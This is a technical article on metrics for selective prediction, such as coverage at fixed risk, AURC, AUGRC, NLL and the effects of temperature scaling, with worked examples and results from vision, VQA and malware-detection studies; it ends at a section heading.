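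Risk at a fixed coverage always exists, but C@$r$ may not. An operator can also check coverage in a running system by counting how often the model responds, whereas checking risk requires labels. A threshold can still miss its intended coverage. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *SelectiveNet* (2019) targeted 75% coverage. Actual coverage on test images was 64.2% when the score was the highest class probability, and 80.2% with a network trained to abstain.

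Comparing models at a fixed risk can reveal differences that their overall accuracy doesn't show. Galil and colleagues found one vision transformer (a type of image classifier) that reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. They also compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with ViT-B/32-SAM, a transformer with lower overall accuracy. ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% at any coverage.

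### The oracle ceiling

The oracle curve puts a limit on C@$r$ that depends on the model's accuracy at full coverage, $a$. At any coverage $c$ above $a$, the oracle's risk is $(c-a)/c$. Keeping this at or below $r$ gives

$$\text{C@}r \le \min\left(1, \frac{a}{1-r}\right).$$

Rabanser states the same limit as the best accuracy possible at a given coverage, $a/c$.

A model with 70% accuracy can cover at most 70.7% of questions at 1% risk, 73.7% at 5%, 77.8% at 10% and 87.5% at 20%. It can cover 100% at 30% risk, which is its error rate. At low risk levels, the maximum coverage is only slightly above the accuracy, so a model needs at least 79.2% accuracy to reach a C@1% of 80%.

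On a small test set, the number of answers must be rounded down to a whole number. With 14 correct predictions out of 20, the formula gives 17.5 answers at 20% risk, so the maximum is 17 answers, or 85% coverage. Ranking A allows 16 answers at that risk, one fewer than the maximum. At 5% risk, the maximum coverage is 70%, but Ranking A reaches only 10% because of an error near the top of its list. A more accurate classifier would not necessarily remove that error.

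### Coverage at risk in visual question answering

Geifman and El-Yaniv reported coverage at fixed risk in 2017, before the abbreviation C@$r$ was in use. On ImageNet, the image classifier VGG-16 reached 23.2% coverage at a desired risk of 2%, 42.8% at 5% and 59.5% at 10%. Their procedure set cautious thresholds, so these figures are somewhat lower than C@$r$ would be.

In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) established C@$r$ as a measure for models that answer questions about images. They used VQA v2, a large collection of such questions with ten human answers each. The answers to its official test questions are not public, so the team split the 214,000 validation questions into three parts: 86,000 to validate the models and train confidence scores, 22,000 to validate the scores, and 106,000 only for the final evaluation. The four models they tested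 were trained on the separate training set.

For each model, they compared the highest class probability with the score from a trained selector, a small two-layer network. The selector takes the model's internal representations of the image and question, along with the model's scores for the possible answers, and predicts how correct the chosen answer is. The selector does not change the answers, so accuracy is the same with both scores and any gain in coverage comes from better ranking.

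| Model | Accuracy | C@1%, class probability | C@1%, selector | C@5%, class probability | C@5%, selector | C@20%, class probability | C@20%, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.63% | 5.84% | 8.30% | 24.03% | 25.87% | 68.63% | 71.37% |
| ViLBERT | 67.51% | 7.49% | 11.26% | 28.56% | 31.07% | 77.40% | 77.59% |
| VisualBERT | 68.44% | 6.85% | 10.67% | 30.34% | 33.07% | 79.33% | 79.60% |
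| CLIP-ViL | 70.01% | 6.83% | 15.66% | 34.08% | 37.92% | 82.30% | 82.74% |

At 1% risk, CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models, could answer only 6.83% of the questions when its highest class probability was used as the score. With the selector, it could answer 15.66%, or about 16,600 test questions instead of 7,200. All the coverages in the table use the best threshold for the test questions, which a deployed system could not know in advance.

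ViLBERT is 2.5 percentage points less accurate than CLIP-ViL, but its C@1% is higher when the highest class probability is used as the confidence score. Whitehead and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy does not guarantee better coverage at low risk. This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the C@1% gap is only 0.66 points, results at 1% risk are noisy, and the comparison is between one run of ViLBERT and an average of ten runs of CLIP-ViL. At 5% risk, CLIP-ViL is well ahead. The selector result is much better evidence, because coverage more than doubled while accuracy stayed the same.

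Because the selector was trained on extra labelled questions, Whitehead and colleagues also tried adding those questions to CLIP-ViL's own training data. On the 22,000 validation questions, this raised C@1% from 3.32% to 6.57% with the highest class probability as the confidence score, while the original model with the selector reached 12.92%. At 20% risk, the retrained model did slightly better, answering 83.25% of the questions compared with 82.27% for the original model with the selector. Whether the extra data was better used to improve the answers or the confidence score therefore depended on the risk level.

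Because VQA v2 gives partial credit, even the best possible ranking can fall short of the upper limit on coverage, $a/(1-r)$, at strict risk levels. An answer that matches at least four of the ten human answers gets full credit, and one that matches fewer can get partial credit. CLIP-ViL has an accuracy of 70.01%, so the formula gives a limit of 70.7% at 1% risk, but the best possible ranking reaches only 65.71%. The gap arises because some of the model's accuracy comes from partly right answers, which also add to the risk. At 10% and 20% risk the formula is exact, because the ranking has already accepted every answer with any credit (77.67% of all answers) and can add only completely wrong ones.

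Partial credit matters for training the selector too. When Whitehead and colleagues trained it to predict only "right" or "wrong" instead of the amount of credit, its C@1% on the validation questions fell from 12.92% to 6.51%. At 20% risk, coverage fell by less than a percentage point.

In *Knowing When to Answer*, Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to questions about videos of musical performances, which require a model to use both picture and sound. They tested five confidence scores on three models at risks of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Their own score starts from the highest class probability and learns when to correct it. The table compares this score with the highest class probability for two of the models.

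| Model and score | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER, class probability | 14.29% | 41.53% | 60.47% | 91.83% |
| QA-TIGER, corrected score | 17.21% | 43.07% | 61.39% | 91.96% |
| QA-TIGER, oracle | 78.08% | 81.37% | 85.89% | 96.93% |
| TSPM, class probability | 8.82% | 30.04% | 49.21% | 87.60% |
| TSPM, corrected score | 8.89% | 35.12% | 54.50% | 88.66% |
| TSPM, oracle | 76.91% | 80.14% | 84.60% | 95.17% |

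Tran and colleagues write that the gains are clearest at the low risk levels of 1% and 5%. The gain for QA-TIGER is largest at 1%, but the gain for TSPM is almost zero at 1% and about five points at 5% and 10%. A paper that reported only C@1% would have missed the TSPM gain. Vector scaling, another of the five scores, rescales the logits class by class. On TSPM it has the lowest C@1% of the five (6.63%), but it gives higher coverage than the highest class probability at 10% and 20%.

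At 1% risk, even the best scores give coverage far below the maximum possible. QA-TIGER with the corrected score reaches 17.21% coverage out of a possible 78.08%, and CLIP-ViL with the selector reaches 15.66% out of 65.71%. Both models answer many more questions correctly than their scores can separate from the wrong answers at that risk level.

### Choosing the risk levels

Ideally, the application determines the risk level. For instance, a hospital might require a model to make no more errors than the people who now do the job. Someone who finds it easier to say how many right answers it would take to make up for an error can derive a risk level from that number. Whitehead and colleagues did this with a score that gives up to one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for a completely wrong answer. They chose the thresholds that maximised this score on validation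 data. The resulting risk was about 18–22% with a penalty of 1, 5–6% with a penalty of 10, and 0.6–1.4% with a penalty of 100. For these models, the customary risk levels of 20%, 5% and 1% therefore correspond roughly to penalties of 1, 10 and 100.

Benchmarks serve many applications, so benchmark papers usually report coverage at several risk levels. Whitehead et al. and Tran et al. both use 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Image classification papers tend to be stricter. *Asymmetric Duos* uses 2%, and Galil et al. use 1%. These levels are conventions, and a level that works well for one task can be useless for another.

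C@$r$ can distinguish between confidence scores only if $r$ is below the model's error rate at full coverage. At or above that rate, the model can answer everything, so C@$r$ saturates at 100% for every score, even a random one. Cattelan and Silva wanted to see how much coverage an image classifier, ResNet-50, would lose on harder pictures while keeping its original accuracy, so they set the target at its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 80.84%. All three scores they tested therefore had 100% coverage on ImageNet. The same target did distinguish between the scores on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test images, where the model's accuracy at full coverage fell to 69.77%. It could restore its original accuracy by answering 76.2% of the cases with the highest class probability as the score, or 78.7% with a tuned score. The oracle ceiling is 86.3%.

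Differences between scores shrink well before C@$r$ reaches 100%. QA-TIGER is wrong on about 23% of the questions, so at a risk level of 20% it needs to decline only about 8% of them. The five scores tested by Tran and colleagues all have a C@20% between 91.3% and 92.0%, but at 1% risk they range from 14.2% to 17.2%. In a table with only the 20% column, the choice of score would hardly seem to matter. Coverage at loose risk levels mostly reflects the model's accuracy, which is also why retraining CLIP-ViL beat the selector at 20% risk.

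As models improve, they reach full coverage at risk levels that were once hard to meet. For a model with 98% accuracy, coverage depends on the confidence score only at risk levels below 2%.

On hard tasks, by contrast, even an oracle can answer few cases at a low risk level. The system for identifying molecules in *When should we trust the annotation?* ranks the right molecule first for only about 13% of the test spectra, so at 5% risk an oracle could answer no more than 14% of cases. The right molecule is among the top 20 candidates for about 48% of the spectra. If including it in that list counts as correct, the system can answer up to 87% of cases at 50% risk. That risk would be far too high for an assistant that gives a single answer, but a system with that risk may still be useful to a chemist who will check a shortlist anyway.

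A risk level can also be too strict to separate the methods. On a harder version of the music questions, with rare question types, four of the five scores gave QA-TIGER a C@1% below 0.5%. At 1% risk, a model must give at least 100 answers before the limit allows one error, so figures this small can depend on a few cases. Abdaljalil and colleagues concentrate on moderate coverages for this reason. A strict level is still worth reporting if the application requires it, but only alongside a looser one that is below the model's error rate.

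## Areas under the curve: summarising every threshold in one number

C@$r$ describes a model at one risk level, and a different level can reverse a comparison. Researchers who want one number for all thresholds usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. If $R_k$ is the risk among the $k$ most confident of $n$ answers,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

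Lower is better. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the model's overall error rate, because its curve is flat on average.

In the example of 20 predictions, averaging the risk columns gives an AURC of 0.170 for ranking A and 0.198 for ranking B. B has the higher C@5%, but A has the better AURC because its lower risk at high coverage outweighs B's lower risk at low coverage.

### How much each error counts

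AURC can also be written as a sum over errors, which shows how much each one matters. Take an error whose confidence score is higher than that of a share $G$ of all cases. The model accepts this error at every coverage from $1-G$ to 1. At coverage $c$ the risk is the number of errors divided by the number of accepted cases, so the error counts in proportion to $1/c$. Its total weight is

$$\int_{1-G}^{1} \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln(1-G).$$

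Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived this weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* and showed that AURC is the average of $-\ln(1-G)$ times the loss. The weights average 1 over all cases, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident errors and less on unconfident ones.

An error's weight rises from 0.11 at the 10th percentile of confidence to 0.69 at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th. The most confident tenth of cases carries a third of the total weight.

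On a test set of $n$ cases, an error at position $k$ from the top has a weight of $1/k + 1/(k+1) + \dots + 1/n$. With 20 cases, this is 3.6 for the first position and 0.05 for the last. Ranking A's error at position 3, one of six, has a weight of 2.1 and accounts for 62% of A's area. If that error moved to the top, A's AURC would rise from 0.170 to 0.245, and B's would be lower.

*Trust, or Don't Predict* (2025) objects that AURC gives no insight into the role of individual predictions. But the weights show how much each error contributes to the area, so anyone can list the largest contributors and examine them. The paper also objects that two models with the same AURC can distribute their errors very differently, which is true of any average over a curve.

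Because AURC is a weighted loss, it can also be used as a training objective. Zhou and colleagues used it to fine-tune classifiers. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares AURC's weights to those of the inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to cases where the model is already confident.

### Excess and normalised AURC

AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as its confidence score, so a single value is hard to interpret, as Cattelan and Silva point out. A classifier with a 5% error rate has an AURC of 0.05 if its confidence score is random, and a classifier with a 30% error rate has about the same AURC if its score is perfect.

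*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* therefore subtracts the area of the oracle ranking, and calls the difference excess AURC. For a large test set and an overall error rate $e$, the oracle's area is approximately

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}} \approx e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

The approximation is very good on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, giving 0.04800 when the exact value is 0.04802. It is poor on 20 predictions, giving 0.050 when the exact value is 0.058. Using the exact value, excess AURC is 0.112 for A and 0.140 for B.

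A perfect score now always gets zero, but a useless one still gets a value that depends on accuracy. The excess AURC of a random score is about 0.05 for a classifier with a 5% error rate and 0.25 for one with a 30% error rate. Cattelan and Silva remove this difference by dividing by the gap between the random and oracle areas:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{e - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

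Normalised AURC is 0 for the oracle and 1 for a random score. Ranking A gets 0.46 and ranking B gets 0.58. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the image classifier whose usual score never brought its risk below 5%, tuning the score cut normalised AURC from 0.44 to 0.17. For VGG16, an older and less accurate classifier, normalised AURC was 0.18 with the highest class probability as the score, and none of the methods tested improved it noticeably.

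The normalisation fixes the two ends of the scale, but the values can still vary with accuracy. After tuning, the more accurate classifiers among the 84 tended to have lower normalised AURC. Cattelan and Silva conclude that more accurate models are also better at predicting their own failures.

Excess and normalised AURC are suitable for judging a confidence score, but they can mislead a user who has to choose between models. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) show why. They took a network that classified 95.3% of 10,000 pictures correctly and turned its least confident correct answers into errors, so the altered network could not be better than the original at any threshold. They then computed AURC and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has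 a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

With 300 added errors, accuracy fell to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. This happened because the new errors all had low confidence and were easy to tell apart from the remaining correct answers. AURC correctly worsened, rising from 0.44% to 0.61%. The formulas above imply that excess AURC would improve from about 0.33% to 0.30%, and normalised AURC from 0.07 to 0.04. A researcher who reported only AUROC, excess AURC and normalised AURC could make a method look better by adding low-confidence errors.

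Ding and colleagues also proved that if two models have the same accuracy, one has the better risk-coverage curve at every coverage exactly when it has the better receiver operating characteristic curve throughout. The summary measures can therefore disagree about two models only if their accuracies differ or their curves cross.

### AUGRC: dividing by all cases

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases, which is relevant to a patient whose scan the model has already accepted. Someone evaluating the whole system does not yet know which cases it will accept and, they say, should measure the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. This share is the generalized risk, and the area under its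 curve is called AUGRC.

AUGRC has a simple formula. Draw two cases at random and use the first one's confidence score as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the model accepts the second case and gets it wrong, which can happen in two ways:

- Both answers are wrong, with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, where acc is the accuracy. In half of these draws the second case has the higher score.
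- The first answer is right and the second is wrong, with probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$. The wrong answer has the higher score with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$.

Adding the two gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two random cases, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the full probability.

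The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds, and the second is the oracle's AUGRC. A random score has an AUGRC of half the error rate, so the maximum is 0.5. In the DenseNet experiment of Ding and colleagues, the 300 added errors raise the AUGRC calculated with the formula from 0.39% to 0.43%, so AUGRC ranks the two networks correctly.

Errors also get much more even weights than in AURC. An error with confidence percentile $G$ has weight $G$, because the model accepts it at a fraction $G$ of all coverages, so the most confident error counts only twice as much as the average case. The most confident tenth of cases carries 19% of the total weight, compared with 33% in AURC.

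### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues require a summary measure to improve whenever either accuracy or ranking quality, measured by AUROC, improves while the other stays fixed. AUGRC meets this requirement, but AURC doesn't. In their toy example with 20 predictions, two confidence scores have equal accuracy and equal AUROC but different AURCs. A third has lower accuracy and AUROC than the first but a better AURC. One very confident error in the first ranking causes both results.

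Ranking A also has such an error, so it can show the same effect. In the table, ranking C has the same accuracy and AUROC as A but no errors in the first ten places, and ranking D has one more error than A.

| Ranking | Positions of errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Normalised AURC | AUGRC | C@5% | C@20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 15, 17, 19, 20 | 70% | 0.774 | 0.170 | 0.46 | 0.093 | 10% | 80% |
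| B | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 20 | 70% | 0.583 | 0.198 | 0.58 | 0.133 | 35% | 40% |
| C | 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18 | 70% | 0.774 | 0.122 | 0.27 | 0.093 | 50% | 65% |
| D | 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16, 19 | 65% | 0.769 | 0.154 | 0.28 | 0.114 | 45% | 60% |

D is worse than A in both accuracy and AUROC, but it has a better AURC. Normalising does not help, because for a given set of predictions it only rescales AURC.

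Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10 in which the system with lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC. That system used MCD-PE, the entropy of predictions averaged over many dropout runs. The other used DG-Res, a score from a network trained with an extra output for abstaining. Four very confident errors, out of the 446 made with DG-Res, caused the first four peaks of its selective risk curve, up to about 27% coverage. The most confident errors of both systems were on pictures that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may magnify the effect of bad labels.

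They also ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets, and their significance tests indicated that both sets of rankings were stable.

The changes in rank vary by dataset, however. The headline result averages ranks over many resampled test sets, but an appendix also lists ranks on the original test sets. There, the same three scores lead by both measures on wildlife photographs, tissue slides and CIFAR-100. On BREEDS, a set of broad object categories, one dropout-based score drops from third place by AURC to seventh by AUGRC, though it is one of five scores whose AUGRCs differ by less than 1%. An entropy score from the network with the abstaining output rises from seventh place to second on the same dataset, which is more meaningful because its AUGRC is clearly lower than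 those of the five.

### When confident errors should count more

The claim that AURC can get worse when the ranking improves depends on measuring ranking quality by AUROC. Moving any error below a correct answer lowers AURC, as does correcting any error while the order stays the same. One measure can improve while the other worsens only when some errors move up the ranking and others move down. Every swap of a right answer with a wrong one counts equally in AUROC, but swaps near the top count more in AURC.

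Going from C to A moves one error up eight places and four others down by a total of eight, so AUROC and AUGRC stay the same. For a user who can tolerate 5% errors, A is much worse, because coverage falls from 50% to 10%. A is better for a user who can tolerate 20% errors, since coverage rises from 65% to 80%. A has the worse AURC, because AURC gives extra weight to confident errors. An even weighting is more neutral for a general benchmark, but AURC's weighting can be useful when a system will answer only its most confident cases.

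In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) chose excess AURC over AUGRC to evaluate software that detects malicious Android apps, because excess AURC gives more weight to low coverages. Confident errors are especially dangerous in this setting because the system accepts them and no analyst reviews the app. The two measures gave similar rankings of the confidence scores in the study, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

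Their own deployment test weakens the argument. They aimed to refer about 12% of apps to analysts on average, a coverage of about 88%. At that coverage the system accepts errors at both the 50th and the 99th percentile of confidence, and both do the same harm. Extra weight on the most confident errors makes sense only if the system will operate at low coverage, or if its coverage is not yet known and could realistically be low.

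AUROC has drawn a similar objection. *PSA*, a forum post on classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in AI systems, recommends that researchers report the share of bad cases caught at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. When accuracy is fixed, AUGRC contains no information beyond AUROC, so it has the same weakness and can't distinguish A from C.

*One Score, Two Decisions* compares two confidence scores for the same predictions, so accuracy is identical and AUGRC must order the scores exactly as AUROC does. The paper therefore reports AUROC with one operating point and doesn't count AUGRC as independent evidence. AUGRC is more useful when accuracy differs between models, since it combines accuracy and ranking quality in one number.

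One of its results also shows how narrow the range of AUGRC can be. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool, was right on 13.3% of cases of very rare diseases. At this accuracy, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.434 for a random confidence score and 0.376 for a perfect one. Exomiser's AUGRC was 0.447 with the top candidate's score as the confidence score and 0.407 with the margin between the top two. The top candidate's score was worse than random, which a reader could easily miss without the values for random and perfect scores.

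AURC remained common in 2026. Luo and colleagues call it a popular summary for language models that abstain, and Gogulapati reports it together with risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Kuboyama uses AUGRC as the target for choosing between models. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, report both areas for a system that sorts scans for biopsy or review. Two simple uncertainty scores did better on both measures than a score based on disagreement between ensemble members. But the areas did not show which score to use, because none was consistently best on the outcomes of the sorting.

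### An area or a point on the curve

An area uses more of the ranking than C@$r$ does. Ranking A has a C@10% of 55% wherever its first error falls among the first eleven answers, but its AURC would range from 0.098 with that error in eleventh place to 0.245 with it in first. An area therefore reflects improvements that leave C@$r$ unchanged, which helps researchers who are developing a score and don't yet have an application in mind. It is also defined for every model, including those that cannot reach the chosen risk level at any threshold.

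But a user cannot tell from an area how many cases the model can answer at an acceptable error rate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a similar problem for a system that must not miss certain critical classes. A score that does well at coverages of 50–70% can have a good area and still be the wrong choice at 80% coverage, as happened in one of the paper's dropout experiments. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports both AURC and coverage at several target risks.

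Neither kind of measure accounts for how serious each error is when the loss only records right or wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026) considers two systems with errors at the same positions in the confidence ranking, one of which is more confident in its more serious error. Both systems have the same AURC and excess AURC. The same is true of any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC and C@$r$. *UtilityBench* also proves that AURC can rank one system higher when an area that accounts for severity ranks the other higher.

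A partial area is a compromise between the whole curve and a single point, averaging only over the coverages that matter for the application. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some range of risk or coverage is irrelevant. In the 20-case example, the average selective risk over the first ten coverages, from 5% to 50%, is 14.3% for A and 6.5% for B. Over the last ten, from 55% to 100%, it is 19.6% for A and 33.0% for B. A laboratory that must answer at least half of its cases should therefore choose A, even though B has lower risk on average at lower coverage.

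Measuring the area separately for high- and low-confidence cases can also reveal differences that the full area averages away. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* tracked excess AURC during training for the 5,000 test pictures with the highest confidence and the 5,000 with the lowest. The ranking within the low-confidence half kept improving until training ended, but the ranking within the high-confidence half was best at an intermediate stage, and the final network's was among the worst.

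## Why coverage is reported beside accuracy and negative log-likelihood

Papers on selective prediction usually report accuracy and NLL alongside risk-coverage measures. For example, *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration in deep learning, reports both with AURC. These measures use different parts of a model's output, so they can rank the same two models differently.

### What each measure depends on

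Accuracy depends only on which answers are right, so it sets an upper limit on coverage but no useful lower limit. For example, a model with 95% accuracy can have a C@1% anywhere from 0% to 96%.

NLL depends on the probability a model gives to the true class, even when the model chooses a different one. Suppose two models choose the same wrong class with a probability of 0.6, but one gives the true class 0.39 and the other 0.01. This example adds 0.94 to the first model's total NLL and 4.6 to the second's. If the confidence score is the highest class probability, the difference has no effect on C@$r$. The difference matters to someone who reads a ranked shortlist of answers, but not to someone who sees only the top one.

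C@$r$ depends only on the order of the cases and the errors among the accepted ones, so it does not measure whether a stated probability of 0.999 is accurate.

Traub and colleagues object to using NLL to compare selective systems because it mixes ranking quality with calibration. They also note that it doesn't apply to scores that don't come directly from the classifier's output. For instance, the number of distinct answers among ten samples can rank cases well but has no NLL. Someone could convert that number into a probability of being right, but the resulting NLL would also reflect the quality of the conversion.

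Scores like this are common for language models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys uncertainty methods for these models and lists ranking as the only kind of evaluation for most of the methods that compare several sampled answers. Two of these methods, Deg and EigV, had the best overall results of the 21 methods that Ou and colleagues tested.

NLL can also be computed on the accepted cases alone. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a paper on estimating uncertainty on very small devices, does this only for methods that give calibrated probabilities.

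### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models classify the same cases into two classes, and both have an accuracy of 95%. Model 1 gives its chosen class a probability of 0.95 every time. Model 2 says 0.9999 on 70% of the cases and gets all of them right. On the other 30%, which contain all of its errors, it says 0.999. Their NLLs are

$$\text{NLL}_1 = -0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.199,$$

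$$\text{NLL}_2 = -0.70 \ln 0.9999 - 0.25 \ln 0.999 - 0.05 \ln 0.001 \approx 0.346.$$

Model 1 is clearly better by this measure. Almost all of model 2's NLL comes from its errors, where it gave the true class a probability of 0.001.

C@1% puts them in the opposite order. All of model 1's scores are tied, so it must answer everything, with 5% errors, or nothing, and its C@1% is therefore 0%. Model 2 makes no errors on the 70% of cases where its score is 0.9999, and its C@1% is 70%.

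Model 1 is the better choice for a user who acts on the probabilities without adjusting them. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of 0.01, so that by Chow's rule a model should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.99. Model 1 would then always abstain, with an average loss of 0.01 per case, while model 2 would always answer, with an average loss of 0.05. But a user with enough labelled cases to find the right threshold for model 2 could abstain on only 30% of cases and reduce the average loss to 0.003.

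NLL can be split into two parts that explain this result. Group the cases by stated confidence. Let $w_g$ be the share of cases in group $g$, $p_g$ the stated confidence and $q_g$ the actual accuracy. With two classes,

$$\text{NLL} = \sum_g w_g H(q_g) + \sum_g w_g \left[ q_g \ln\frac{q_g}{p_g} + (1-q_g)\ln\frac{1-q_g}{1-p_g} \right],$$

where $H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$. The first sum is small when the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. The second is the penalty for poor calibration, and is zero when every stated confidence equals the actual accuracy. Model 1 has 0.199 in the first sum and zero in the second. Model 2 has 0.135 and 0.211, so it separates its errors better but loses more through its overconfidence.

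Changing model 2's stated probabilities, without changing any of its answers, can reverse the order by NLL:

| Model | Confidence on the easier 70% | Confidence on the other 30% | NLL | C@1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0% |
| Model 2 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.346 | 70% |
| Model 2, logits divided by 2.7 | 0.968 | 0.928 | 0.173 | 70% |
| Model 2, second group corrected | 0.9999 | 0.833 | 0.135 | 70% |
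| Model 2, both groups merged | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0% |

In the last row, model 2 has become identical to model 1. Merging the groups makes model 2 perfectly calibrated and improves its NLL, but removes the information that made it useful for selective prediction. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun et al., 2025) makes the general point that a model that always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but cannot decide when to abstain.

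The two measures can disagree even when a model is well calibrated. Suppose a third model, also with 95% accuracy, assigns a confidence of 0.985 to 92% of the cases and 0.5475 to the rest, and is right exactly that often in each group. Its NLL is 0.127, which is lower than model 2's even after the correction to the second group. But its most confident group has 1.5% errors, so its C@1% is 0%. At a risk level of 2%, it can answer 92% of cases, while model 2 still answers 70%. NLL averages over all cases, so a model can have a low NLL without having any group of answers reliable enough for a strict risk limit.

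### Does temperature scaling change the curve?

Recalibration methods adjust a trained model's probabilities to match how often it is right. If the adjustment is a strictly increasing function of the confidence score, the order of the cases stays the same, so the risk-coverage curve and C@$r$ don't change.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, apply this argument to two common methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression. Neither method reverses the order of two cases, but both can map different scores to the same value. Rabanser and Papernot warn that binning destroys the order within each bin, and the last row of the table above shows how much such ties can reduce coverage.

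Temperature scaling, the most popular calibration method, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does too. Practitioners usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on a set of labelled cases.

Whitehead and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their experiments because, they wrote, it cannot change the confidence ranking and has no effect on the risk-coverage curve. Cattelan and Silva, however, measured a large effect on one image classifier. The explanation lies in the number of classes and in how the model computes its probabilities. If $z_1$ is the highest logit, the highest class probability at temperature $T$ is

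$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne 1} e^{-(z_1 - z_k)/T}}.$$

With two classes, the sum has only one term, so the confidence at a given temperature depends only on the gap between the two logits. A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling cannot reorder two-class confidences.

With three or more classes, it can. Take one case with logits (0.5, 0, −10) and another with logits (1, 0, 0):

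| Temperature | Confidence, logits (0.5, 0, −10) | Confidence, logits (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.576 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.787 |

The first case has one close rival to the top class, and the second has two that are further behind. At a temperature of 1, the two rivals together lower confidence more than the single close one. Lower temperatures give more weight to the closest rival, so below about 0.72 the first case has the lower confidence. As the temperature approaches zero, the confidence ranking approaches a ranking by the margin between the two highest logits. At very high temperatures, it approaches a ranking by how far the top logit is above the average logit.

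Whitehead and colleagues' statement is therefore wrong for a softmax over many answers, which is how they describe their score. It is right for models that give each answer its own probability through a sigmoid, because the highest probability then depends only on the highest logit. Wieczorek and colleagues explain that the models they tested on VQA v2 use sigmoids because a question can have several acceptable answers. On a task with two possible answers, they also found that temperature scaling cut one model's calibration error from 0.041 to 0.012 but left its coverage at every risk level unchanged. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence.

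When temperature scaling can reorder cases, the size of the effect depends on the model and on how the temperature is chosen. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva found that normalised AURC fell from 0.44 to 0.351 with the temperature that gave the best NLL, and to 0.196 with the temperature that gave the best AURC. Tuning for NLL therefore missed most of the possible gain. For VGG16, neither temperature made a noticeable difference. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but barely changed excess AURC. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most.

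Cattelan and Silva conclude that calibration and selective classification are distinct problems, and that improving one may harm the other. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* argues that they are closely linked. Its argument assumes a confidence score that perfectly separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. If the model then assigns a probability of 1 to each right answer and spreads its probability evenly over all classes when it is wrong, its calibration error cannot increase. This shows that perfect ranking makes good calibration possible, but not that good calibration produces good ranking, and model 1 is a case where it doesn't.

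A stricter form of calibration does constrain ranking. Rabanser and Papernot discuss multicalibration, which requires stated probabilities to match actual accuracy within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. If model 1 makes the same errors as model 2, it is right on 100% of the easier cases and 83% of the others, but always assigns 95% confidence. It would fail multicalibration if the easier cases were one of the subgroups. The usual calibration error groups cases only by stated confidence, so it cannot detect this problem.

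### Variational training: similar accuracy, different coverage

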